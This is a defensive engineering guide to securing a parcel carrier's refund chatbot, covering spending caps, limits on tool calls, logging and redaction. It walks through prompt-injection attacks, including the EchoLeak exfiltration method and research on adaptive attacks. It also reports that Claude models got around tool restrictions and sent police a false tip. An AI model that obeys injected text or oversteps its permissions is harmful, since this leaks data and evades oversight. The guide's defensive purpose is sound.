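A monthly limit at OpenAI stops calls only if an administrator also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI has changed how these limits work more than once. When it introduced project limits, the developer Willison (2024) noted that calls above the limit would fail. A later thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes documentation in which project budgets only sent alerts. An old setting may therefore not work as intended, and the quickest way to check is to test it with a very small limit.

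Anthropic's standard monthly caps are USD 500, USD 1,000 and USD 200,000, depending on the customer's tier. A firm that spends USD 3,000 a month needs the highest cap. A thief spending USD 125,000 an hour would take more than an hour and a half to reach it, so the firm should set a lower limit of its own. Anthropic lets customers divide an account into workspaces with separate limits, but the default workspace cannot have a spending limit, so the chatbot's key belongs in another one. The firm can use Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* to build its own alerts for each key.

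Google Cloud lets calls already in progress finish after a cap takes effect, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap. It recommends setting the cap slightly below the amount the customer can afford. On the Gemini API, agent sessions and batch jobs can also exceed a project's cap. Prepaying limits the loss to the remaining balance, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups without a monthly maximum.

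Amazon has only recently offered convenient caps. On 1 December 2026 it announced spending limits for users and groups in Amazon Bedrock Gateway (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*). In its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能* (PR Newswire), Amazon promises to enforce these limits before a request reaches the model. Kelly writes that administrators can block requests when spending reaches the limit, so a firm should check whether this happens automatically. In September Amazon also announced limits that pause a whole project, but Heaton (2026), in *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, notes that only some customers have them yet.

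An older Amazon account may still depend on AWS Budgets, which updates every 8 to 12 hours. A theft like the one Antipov reports could begin and end before the next alert. AWS re:Post, Amazon's advice site for customers, recommends pairing each budget with a step that enforces it. Its article *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a home-made solution that blocks users about an hour late if it reads billing data and almost immediately if it reads the log of model calls. The faster version costs about USD 12 a month more, which is little compared with the USD 125,000 that an hour can cost.

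Microsoft Azure budgets have traditionally sent alerts without stopping calls. A firm that uses models through Azure should check whether a budget stops calls on its own account before relying on one, and may need to enforce the cap in a gateway.

### Why the application's limits do not stop a thief

A thief who has the provider key can call the model provider directly, without going through the chatbot. Muncaster reports that the LLMjacking groups work this way. The software firm's server never receives these calls, so its counters do not record them. The application could show USD 60 of spending for the day while the provider's bill passes USD 100,000.

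A large gap between the firm's own call records and the provider's usage data is a good warning sign, so the firm can compare the two every few minutes and raise an alarm if the provider has counted noticeably more calls.

To stop a thief with a stolen key, the firm needs controls at the provider, such as restricting the key to the server's network address, cancelling the key and capping the account's spending. A limit on one key or service is weaker than a cap on the whole account. TechRadar quotes Google on a group that used its access to create more API keys and switch on more services, quickly running up more than USD 100,000 in charges. Another thief kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits, while tracking the costs on the victim's billing page.

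The cap should cover everything a thief could reach with the chatbot's credential, and that credential must not be able to raise the cap. Only two or three people at the software firm need permission to change it, and none of the firm's programs do. Covering everything is harder on Google Cloud, where each cap applies to one service in one project. A thief who could create a new project there would start without a cap, so the chatbot's credential should not have permission to create projects either.

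Rate limits slow the thief down. In the highest of Anthropic's standard tiers, a customer can send the Fable 5 models 4 million uncached model tokens a minute and receive 800,000. At Fable 5.2's prices, that is USD 64 a minute, or USD 3,840 an hour, plus a little for cached text. This is about 3% of the USD 125,000 an hour in Antipov's case. A workspace with a tenth of those limits could lose at most USD 384 an hour on that model's uncached text, which would give staff time to wake up and cancel the key.

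### Keeping the chatbot running at the cap

The main objection to hard caps is that they break working services. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) replies that he expects most businesses and individuals to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than USD 10,000, and wants customers who disagree to opt out. That is convincing for accidental overspending, but an attacker may want to cause the errors. If the chatbot has a single budget of USD 100 a day and a conversation costs 12 cents, a script could shut it down for everyone in minutes by holding about 830 conversations.

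Separate budgets solve most of this. On an ordinary day the software firm spends USD 60 on the carrier's chatbot, and it could divide a daily maximum of USD 120 like this:

| Who can use it | Daily budget | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitors | USD 20 | The chat window links to the tracking page and the refund policy |
| Signed-in customers | USD 80 | A cheaper model answers questions but cannot pay refunds |
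| The carrier's service staff | USD 20, which nobody else can use | Staff use the order system directly |

An attacker who doesn't sign in can now exhaust only the first budget. An attacker with many customer accounts could exhaust the second, but the carrier's staff could still use the model to help people who phone. The firm should switch to the cheaper model before the budget runs out, perhaps when 80% has been spent. If that model costs a tenth as much per conversation, the remaining USD 16 covers about 1,330 conversations instead of 133. The cheaper model may be easier to trick, so it should have access to fewer functions.

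These budgets add up to at most USD 3,720 in a 31-day month, so spending within them would never reach a cap of USD 4,000 at the provider. The cap would also stop a thief, but at the rate in Antipov's case, the thief could reach it in under two minutes. The chatbot would then go offline, possibly until the end of the month.

For that case, the firm can set up a second project with its own key and a small cap, and keep the key where the chatbot's server cannot read it. The account's overall cap has to be higher than the two projects' caps combined, or a thief could use up the backup's share too. The backup also needs separate funding. On Google's prepaid plan, every key linked to a billing account stops working when the balance reaches zero, so the backup needs a different billing account or a different provider.

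The application must recognise why a call failed before it can switch to the backup. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate error codes for a customer's own cap, a limit that OpenAI assigned and an empty prepaid balance. Retrying does not help with any of them. Anthropic's API returns the same general error type when an account reaches its tier's cap as when it sends calls too fast, so the application has to read the more detailed code. An application that keeps retrying instead of switching to the backup would leave customers waiting without a reply.

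Someone also has to restore normal service, and should cancel the stolen key before raising the cap. On Google Cloud, if an administrator lifts a cap that has already taken effect, the service runs without one for the rest of that month. Increasing the cap amount instead keeps the protection. Recovery can take up to an hour either way.

How high to set the provider's cap depends on how much harm an outage would do. A medical helpline might choose ten times its spending in its busiest month and pay someone to watch the alerts at night. The carrier's customers can still track parcels on the website during an outage, so a cap slightly above the planned maximum is enough.

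## What should the model be allowed to do through external APIs?

A spending cap limits what the software firm pays for model calls, but it doesn't protect the carrier's customer data or the money a misled chatbot could pay out in refunds. The two companies must therefore decide which functions the model can request, with what arguments, and which requests need a person's approval. They should assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the model writes, because no known method prevents it.

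Neither NIS2 nor the GDPR mentions prompt injection. The controls on tool calls are good practice unless a contract requires them, but they are the most direct way to meet both laws' general duties to keep systems and data secure.

### Why the model cannot protect itself

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers that the common comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that the two have similar fixes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model receives that line as the same kind of input as the recruiter's request.

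Researchers have tried to add the missing distinction by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking untrusted text, or running a detector over it first. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, expects such methods to make attacks harder but not end them, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The carrier can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the order system check a user-bound access token, but it has no such fix for the model. The NCSC advises considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit a language model.

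### Tests with attackers who adapt

Defences against prompt injection often do well in their inventors' tests because those tests reuse old attack texts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with programs that tried an attack text and revised it based on the result. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents that worked on the same attack and shared notes. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

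| Defence | Fixed texts or a weaker attacker | Adaptive texts or a stronger attacker | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking which text to trust | About 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | About 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Training on examples of attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, no outside defences | 24% | 66% within 150 tries, 90% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |
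| Gemini 4 Argon, no outside defences | 0% | 13% within 150 tries, 34% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |

Detectors did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and the adaptive programs got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the programs could see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't. But many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile and presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. For example, an attacker's refund request looks normal in a chatbot that exists to pay refunds.

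The Gemini figures come from 100 invented scenarios with harmless goals, such as getting an assistant to record a blood pressure reading while it booked a tutor. Models might resist harmful requests more often. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences switched on, the agents still succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, using at most 25 tries each. The gap between the two models in the table is also a reason to give a cheaper backup model fewer functions.

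*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded in a public competition, depending on the model. These figures count every attempt separately and look far more reassuring than the Gemini figures, which count a scenario as lost if any attempt works. Even at 0.5%, 150 independent attempts give an attacker a 53% chance of at least one success. The competitors knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, but anyone could easily practise on the carrier's chatbot by sending themselves a parcel, writing a delivery note and asking the chatbot about it.

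The best evidence for defences inside the model comes from *CoER* (2026), in which attacks on a specially trained model succeeded in at most 7 of 1,187 cases, even after the attacking model had trained further against it. However, the same team built the attacker and the defender, and MetaSecAlign's 2% also looked good until other researchers attacked it. *CounterSteer* (2026) compares defences for a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, and finds that they cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 67% to between 14% and 53%. These reductions are worth having, but the software firm still shouldn't give the model any right that would be ruinous if an attacker used it.

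### The refund function

A convenient refund function would accept an order number, an amount and a bank account, and a misled model could use it to send any sum to anyone. The software firm can test a design by asking whether the carrier would put the same function behind a web form that any customer could fill in. A function that passes this test accepts only an order number and a reason, and ordinary code does the rest:

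1. Reject any function that is not on the fixed list for this conversation.
2. Check the form of the arguments. The order number must be a whole number of the right length, and the reason must be "damaged", "lost" or "late".
3. Confirm that the order belongs to the customer named in the access token.
4. Confirm from the carrier's records that the order is recent enough and has had no refund.
5. Read the refundable amount from the order.
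6. Compare the amount with the carrier's limits.
7. Pay the card that paid for the order, with a payment reference unique to that refund.

The software firm's application can do the first two steps. The others belong in the carrier's refund service, which holds the payment key, so a fault in the chatbot cannot skip them. If the connection breaks just after a payment, the application cannot determine whether the refund went through. It can safely try again with the same unique reference if the payment company recognises repeated references.

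None of these steps can establish whether the parcel was crushed. A customer can lie to a chatbot as easily as to a web form, so the carrier also needs to limit the total it pays out. Suppose it receives 40 refund claims a day, 34 of them for EUR 50 or less and averaging EUR 25. Automatically refunding claims of up to EUR 50 would then cost about EUR 850 a day, and a daily maximum of EUR 1,500 would leave room for days with more claims. If 200 people read on a forum that the chatbot approves a refund for any parcel reported as crushed, they could claim EUR 10,000 overnight, but the refund service would stop paying at EUR 1,500.

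Once the refund service reaches that daily maximum, the chatbot should keep accepting claims and queue them for staff. An attacker could use up the maximum, but honest customers would only wait longer for their money. As with model spending, the service must reserve each amount before paying it, or simultaneous claims could exceed the maximum.

### Read-only by default

A model can misuse a function even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a credential or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged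 to US federal, state or local agencies.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, in which it claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of this and the other cases minimal, but it has not named the organisations involved. It has since restricted some kinds of internet access for models in testing.

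A tool that could read web pages but not submit forms would have prevented the police tip. For the same reason, every new function in the carrier's chatbot should start read-only, and a named person should approve any function that changes something. Order look-ups should use a credential that cannot alter an order. The refund function should appear in the model's list of available functions only after a signed-in customer has opened a claim for a particular parcel, so a customer who asks about opening hours can't accidentally trigger a refund.

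A refused action must stay blocked even if the model tries to do it another way. If the refund function accepted an amount, a model that had just failed to refund EUR 80 could request two refunds of EUR 40. This could happen without any malicious instruction if a customer kept asking for her money. The refund service prevents it by reading the amount from the order and refunding each order only once. Limiting the number of steps in a task also gives the model fewer chances to find a workaround.

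### EchoLeak and the way out for data

Read-only access protects the carrier's money and records, but a model that can read private data can also leak it. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which Aim Security found in January 2025.

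The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal files and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee didn't have to click anything, because their software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

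The attack got past all three of Microsoft's defences. A detector missed the attack's instructions because they were worded like a normal business request. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in one particular format. The browser could load images only from a list of permitted addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any address it was given.

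Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two official severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The data left from the provider's own servers, so the victim's network monitoring might not have recorded anything. The carrier's monitoring could likewise miss a leak from its chatbot, which runs on the software firm's servers.

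Such leaks need three things together, which the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. The carrier's chatbot has the first two, since it reads customers' records and senders' delivery notes. Blocking the third is usually easier than removing either of the others. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic does this in its own chat service, where Claude's page-fetching tool could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This is meant to stop a model that follows a hostile instruction from adding private data to an address the attacker chose, but Ayush Paul found a loophole in July 2026. Willison (2025) noted that when Anthropic first offered a similar tool to developers, it recommended using it only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

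The refund chatbot doesn't need to open web pages, so the software firm's server can refuse every outgoing connection except those to the model provider, the carrier's order system and refund service, and the log store. If a later function needs to fetch pages, the firm should check the final address after every redirect, because a link shortener on the permitted list can redirect to any site. The list should also exclude any service that fetches other pages on request, as the Teams service did.

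Data can also leak through the model's reply, so the application should treat the reply as untrusted input. The chat window can display replies as plain text, without images or code. For links, the model can choose "tracking page" or "refund policy" from a short list, and the application inserts the real address. If the application uses an order number from the model in a database query, it should use a parameterised query to prevent SQL injection.

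An output filter can add protection. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), such a filter let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. EchoLeak is a reason for caution, since Copilot's filter also worked until someone wrote a link differently. Allowing only plain text is safer than trying to recognise every dangerous format.

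### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

The simplest way to isolate a delivery note is to leave it out of what the look-up function returns. The chatbot needs only a parcel's status, delivery date and price to answer most questions. For everything else, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. The sender of a parcel has no right to trigger refunds in the recipient's chat, so once the model has read the sender's note, the application should withdraw the refund function for the rest of the conversation.

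Marking the note as untrusted is a poor substitute. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), it reduced the attack success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, but only from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1, and made practically no difference on Kimi K2.5.

Some tasks do require untrusted text and a powerful function together. For these, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL in 2025, which separates planning from reading. Suppose a customer asks for a refund if the driver's note says that her parcel arrived damaged:

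1. A planning model receives her request and the descriptions of the functions, but no order data. It writes a short program that fetches the order, asks whether the note reports damage and, if so, requests a refund.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the note and stores it where the planning model cannot read it.
3. A second model, which has no functions, reads the note and answers yes or no.
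4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where every argument came from and who may read it, then allows or refuses the call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these rules as small Python functions.

If the note contains a hidden instruction to refund ten other orders, the instruction has no effect, because nothing in the note can add a step to the program. The note can still change a "no" to a "yes", which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls branch steering. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it wouldn't protect the carrier from a dishonest customer, and the carrier would still need the limits on amounts.

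CaMeL can leave more tasks unfinished. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models, in systems where several agents shared each task and every agent used CaMeL. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model writes its program before any data arrive, so it has to know the format of every reply in advance. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports task performance "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent on an earlier benchmark. The loss evidently depends on the task and the model, so a firm would have to measure it on its own conversations.

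In a second test, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. These percentages alone are weak evidence, because the attacks were fixed texts and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL. CaMeL's structure is a better reason for confidence, because the second model has no functions to call, however an attack is worded.

In every attack that still succeeded, one agent passed on text from an untrusted source in its request to another agent, which treated the text as an instruction. A successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack in the test succeeded against it, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average. CaMeLoT, another successor, adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it.

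The carrier's chatbot probably doesn't need any of these systems. It has only two functions and one refund procedure, so the software firm's developers can write the program themselves. The model then only identifies which order the customer means and what went wrong with it. Because the model doesn't plan the steps, a hidden instruction can't change them. CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant that handles requests nobody can predict.

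### What a person should approve

Some actions could do too much harm to leave to automatic checks, especially if nobody can undo them. For the carrier, these are refunds above EUR 50 and any refund to a new bank account. A member of staff has to approve them, because a customer's own confirmation protects her from mistakes but doesn't stop her from claiming a refund she isn't owed.

The member of staff should not rely on the model's account of the case. In most of the competition scenarios designed by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted only if the model's final answer gave no sign of it, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. They add that the full record of an agent's tool calls is usually too long for a person to check effectively. The approval screen should therefore take the order, amount, destination and any earlier refunds directly from the carrier's own systems, and show the model's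 summary separately, if at all. Each approval should cover one exact payment, and the refund service must request new approval if the amount or destination changes.

Approval works less well the more often people have to give it. Checking all 40 claims a day at three minutes each would take two hours, and a clerk with other work to do would soon be approving them in seconds. Checking only the six claims above EUR 50 would take 18 minutes. But if one in 500 of those is fraudulent, the clerk will see a bad one only about every 83 days, after approving hundreds of good ones, and few people still read requests carefully by then.

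The carrier can measure this fatigue by adding a fake bad claim to the queue every week or so. If staff catch 15 out of 20, roughly a quarter of similar real claims are probably getting through, and the carrier should lower its limits or give the work to someone with more time. The refund service can also hold each day's payments until the next morning, so that staff can cancel a suspicious batch before any money leaves. Card refunds are hard to recall once the payment company has sent them.

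## What should be logged, and what should be redacted?

Limits and approvals will sometimes fail, and the carrier will then have to work out what the chatbot did from its logs, which are lists of events that software writes as they happen. An LLM application should log security records separately from conversation content. Security records show who did what, when, with which credential and at what cost. Conversation content includes the customer's messages, the model's replies and any documents in the context. Security records are small and contain little personal data, while conversation content can contain almost anything, because customers type whatever they like.

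### A sample entry

When the chatbot refunded EUR 40 for the crushed parcel, the software firm's server could have recorded the tool call like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4180552 |
| Time | 2026-12-03T14:07:22.418Z |
| Conversation | c-91764 |
| Customer | p-7f3a09 (a pseudonym) |
| Credentials | Provider key no. 7, access token no. 5c21 |
| Model | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Documents in the context | Refund policy version 14, order 60977 |
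| Function and arguments | Refund: order 60977, reason "damaged" |
| Decision | Allowed, below the limit for staff approval |
| Result | EUR 40 paid, payment reference r-60977-1 |
| Model tokens | 3,500 in, 300 out |
| Cost | USD 0.04 |

The entry identifies each credential by its number and omits the credential itself, so a thief who reads the log can't use the credential. The server should log the request before acting on it and add the result afterwards. If the server crashes in between, the log will still show an unfinished refund. For an order look-up, the entry should also name the kinds of data returned, such as "status" or "address", without their values.

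If a provider key is stolen, the firm can subtract the calls it logged under that key's ID from the provider's usage records for the key. The thief probably made the remaining calls.

The log entry for a wrong refund records the customer account, the order, the stated reason and the rule that allowed the payment, but it doesn't show why the model chose "damaged" as the reason. Somebody has to read the conversation to find out whether the customer lied, the model misinterpreted her message or a document contained a hidden instruction.

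After a data leak, the look-up entries show which orders the application returned and what kinds of data they included. The carrier can then count the people affected, a figure it needs for any report to the authorities. Without those entries, it may have to assume that the attacker saw every order.

### Point 3.2 of the Implementing Regulation's annex

The Implementing Regulation, which probably binds only the software firm, covers monitoring and logging in point 3.2 of its annex. The first column summarises the European Commission's text, and the examples in the second are only suggestions.

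| What point 3.2 requires | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Log, where appropriate, network traffic, sign-ins, access to systems and applications, changes to users and their rights, administrators' actions, changes to critical settings and backups, security tools' alerts, use of system resources, physical access, use of network equipment, environmental events, and the starting or stopping of logs | Calls to the order system, changes to the system prompt, model tokens used |
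| Review the logs regularly, set alarm thresholds where appropriate, and respond to alarms in good time | An alarm when refunds in one hour reach three times the usual number |
| Keep and back up logs for a period fixed in advance, and protect them from unauthorised access or changes | A log store that the chatbot's server can't edit |
| Synchronise clocks, as far as feasible | The application, gateway and refund service use the same time source |
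| List the systems that produce logs, make logging redundant and monitor separately whether it works | An alert when no entry has arrived for five minutes |
| Review the procedures and the list regularly and after significant incidents | Adding a new function's calls to the log before it goes live |

The listed events do not include the text of conversations, so the firm can comply without keeping transcripts. The annex also sets no retention period.

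*Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025), written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives more detailed but non-binding advice. It recommends choosing a retention period based on business needs, risks and legal duties, and deleting the data when that period ends. Backup logs should be kept for at least as long as the interval between reviews. The guidance's list of evidence for auditors gives the opposite rule, which must be a mistake, since a firm that reviewed its logs monthly but deleted them after two weeks would never see half of them. The sample alarm thresholds include three account lockouts within 15 minutes and traffic 50% above normal within 10 minutes.

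Clocks on different systems need to agree because an investigator has to combine the systems' logs. If the order system's clock is three minutes slow, a look-up made just after the customer signed in could appear to have happened before. Moulinos and Theocharidou recommend using several time sources and an authenticated time protocol, so that an intruder can't shift the clocks.

Article 12 of the AI Act adds a logging duty for high-risk systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The refund chatbot is not high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty takes effect on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk duties. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but Article 12 specifies their exact contents only for remote biometric identification.

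Deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, and the system's purpose may require longer. Other laws can override this, particularly data protection law, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. If the carrier used a high-risk system to assign routes to its drivers and a supplier held the logs, their contract should specify who is responsible for keeping them.

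### Keeping the log out of the application's reach

If the chatbot's server can edit the log, an intruder who takes over the server can delete the evidence. The server's credential should therefore only allow it to add entries. The log should be stored in a separate cloud account with different administrators. Many storage services can also block all deletions until a set date.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. The log store computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

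*h*(*n*) = H(*h*(*n* − 1), entry *n*)

H is a hash function. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An intruder with control of the log store could recompute them all, so the firm should send the latest fingerprint every hour to the carrier, whose copy the intruder can't change.

Neither measure stops an intruder from adding false entries or leaving real ones out. The order system, the refund service and the payment company should therefore keep separate logs, and somebody should compare them. A refund that appears in the payment company's log but not in the chatbot's needs an explanation. The model should have no function that can read or change logs.

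If the log store stops working, the chatbot can still answer questions about opening hours, but it should stop paying refunds.

### The conflict with the GDPR

Good security requires detailed logs, but the GDPR limits how much personal data they may contain. Under Article 5, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as it needs it (storage limitation). The maximum fine for breaching these principles is EUR 20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is twice the maximum for poor security under Article 32, so logging everything as a precaution can lead to a larger fine than logging too little.

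Customers can also ask the carrier for a copy of their data or ask it to erase the data, and the carrier must normally respond within a month. A request for a copy covers transcripts and any security records that the carrier can link to the customer. If a transcript mentions a neighbour who accepted the parcel, the carrier must consider the neighbour's rights before releasing the transcript.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data the carrier needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. These probably cover the security record of a recent refund, but are unlikely to cover a two-year-old chat about opening hours.

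Erasure is difficult if nobody can change the log. The firm can solve this by keeping conversation content in a separate store and encrypting each conversation with its own key. To erase a conversation, the firm deletes its key. The text is then unreadable even in old backups, as long as they don't contain a copy of the key. Deleting the key also leaves the hash chain of security records intact.

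### Full transcripts or none?

The best reason to keep full transcripts is that without the text, nobody can tell whether a planted note misled the model. Transcripts also help settle disputes about what the chatbot promised, and developers need real conversations to find its mistakes. An attack may go unrecognised for months, until someone publishes the method.

But a store of every conversation is worth stealing. It contains details the carrier never asked for, such as the medicine in a parcel or the hospital stay that made a customer miss a delivery. Most of the conversations are also never needed. If the chatbot has 500 conversations a day and staff need to look into one a week, the firm stores 3,500 conversations for each one they read.

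The usual compromise is to keep content briefly and security records for longer. For the carrier, it might look like this:

| Data | Kept for | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation content | 30 days | Two named people, who record a reason each time |
| Content linked to a complaint or suspected attack | Until the case closes | The people working on it |
| Security records | 12 months | Security staff |
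| Daily totals of calls and costs | Several years | Anyone at either company |

No law sets these retention periods, but the carrier must be able to justify them. Thirty days is enough for content if nearly all complaints arrive sooner, which the carrier can check against past complaints. Security records need to be kept longer because an intruder can go unnoticed for months. The short period for content means the firm will occasionally lack the text it needs to explain an old attack, which is reasonable because the firm then holds one month of private conversations instead of twelve. As controller, the carrier decides the periods and puts them in its contract with the software firm.

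The firm should also log who opens a transcript, as Moulinos and Theocharidou suggest for log files in general.

### A redaction pipeline

Redaction removes or masks personal data and secrets in free text. A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Search for details the application already knows, such as the signed-in customer's name and address.
2. Search for data with a fixed format, such as email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and IBANs.
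3. Run a trained model that recognises names and addresses from the surrounding words.
4. Replace each detail with a label or a pseudonym.
5. Have people check a sample of the results.

Checksums make the second step more precise. To test an IBAN, the software moves its first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 (A) to 35 (Z), and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. Only about one in 97 random strings of the right shape passes, so the software rarely mistakes a parcel number for a bank account. But an IBAN with one mistyped digit fails the test and would stay in the log, although anyone could guess the account from it. The software should therefore also remove IBAN-shaped strings that fail the test if they follow words such as "IBAN" or "account".

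For the fourth step, a keyed hash turns the same detail into the same pseudonym every time:

pseudonym = HMAC(secret key, detail)

If a firm replaces each phone number in its logs with a hash calculated using a secret key, staff can see that one number appears in ten conversations without seeing the number itself. An ordinary hash, which uses no key, would not protect the number. A Dutch mobile number is "06" followed by eight digits, so a computer that calculates a million ordinary hashes a second can try all 100 million possibilities in 100 seconds. The secret key prevents this as long as the firm stores it separately from the logs. Using a new key every month also stops anyone from following a customer through a whole year of text.

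The people who check samples need training. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) reports that human annotators found 2% of personal details in European Portuguese in a pilot and 97% in later production work.

### Before the model call or before storage

Redacting personal data before the model call keeps it from the model provider as well as out of the logs. Redaction has to be fast, and it has to be reversible because the application may need to put the customer's real name back into the reply. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced each name with a numbered label such as "PERSON_1", so the model could still tell two people apart. Their recommended design took about 13 milliseconds, compared with more than nine seconds for a typical model call.

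Redaction also removes details the model may need. If a customer asks whether her parcel went to her old address, a chatbot without the address can't answer. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) found little loss when software predicted the outcome of human rights cases from redacted text. The software scored 0.86 both with the original text and with labels in place of personal details. However, that task doesn't depend on anyone's address, while a parcel enquiry often does.

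Redaction before storage can be slower, and it can be permanent because nobody needs to restore the details. It does not affect the copy the model provider received, which is a matter for the provider's contract. It also fails if the raw text reaches storage by another route. Error reports and debugging tools often save the whole prompt, so they need the same filter.

The carrier's chatbot should use both. The look-up function can leave out addresses the model doesn't need, a quick filter can replace what remains before the call, and a stricter filter can clean the text before storage.

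### How well do detectors work?

Researchers describe a detector by its recall, the share of personal details it finds, and its precision, the share of its finds that really are personal details. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Yashwant and colleagues report 88.9% recall with patterns and known names alone, and 100% after adding entity recognition. The patterns missed every name that the application didn't already know. The perfect score is weak evidence because all 100 test documents were invented CVs in one layout, with only ten first names, ten surnames and five referee names.

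In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free detector that firms can run on their own computers, and reported a recall of 98%. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) then tested it on other text, including customer-support messages, and compared it with Presidio, a free detector from Microsoft. The table gives F1 scores, with OpenAI's own results taken from its model card (OpenAI, 2026).

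| Language | Privacy Filter, OpenAI's test | Privacy Filter, support messages | Presidio, support messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | – | 0.534 | – |
| Dutch | 0.914 | 0.608 | – |
| English | 0.934 | 0.596 | 0.430 |
| French | 0.927 | 0.620 | 0.414 |
| German | 0.926 | 0.601 | 0.367 |
| Italian | 0.921 | – | – |
| Spanish | 0.933 | 0.645 | 0.366 |

The low scores for support messages matter less when the filter is used on logs. In English, Privacy Filter found 84% of the details, but more than half of what it marked was wrong, partly because Uppala counted a match only if it began and ended at exactly the right character. Removing too much from a log does little harm, but removing too much before a model call could delete an order number the model needs.

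The F1 score here depends more on the type of detail than on the language. In the English support messages, it was 0.975 for email addresses but only 0.394 for names and 0.304 for postal addresses, which a parcel carrier's customers mostly write about. Searching for known names and addresses is therefore especially valuable.

In OpenAI's own tests, the filter found 92% of phone numbers that followed words such as "my home number is", but only 32% of those that stood alone. Chat customers often send only the number because the chatbot has just asked for it, so the software should check each message together with the question before it.

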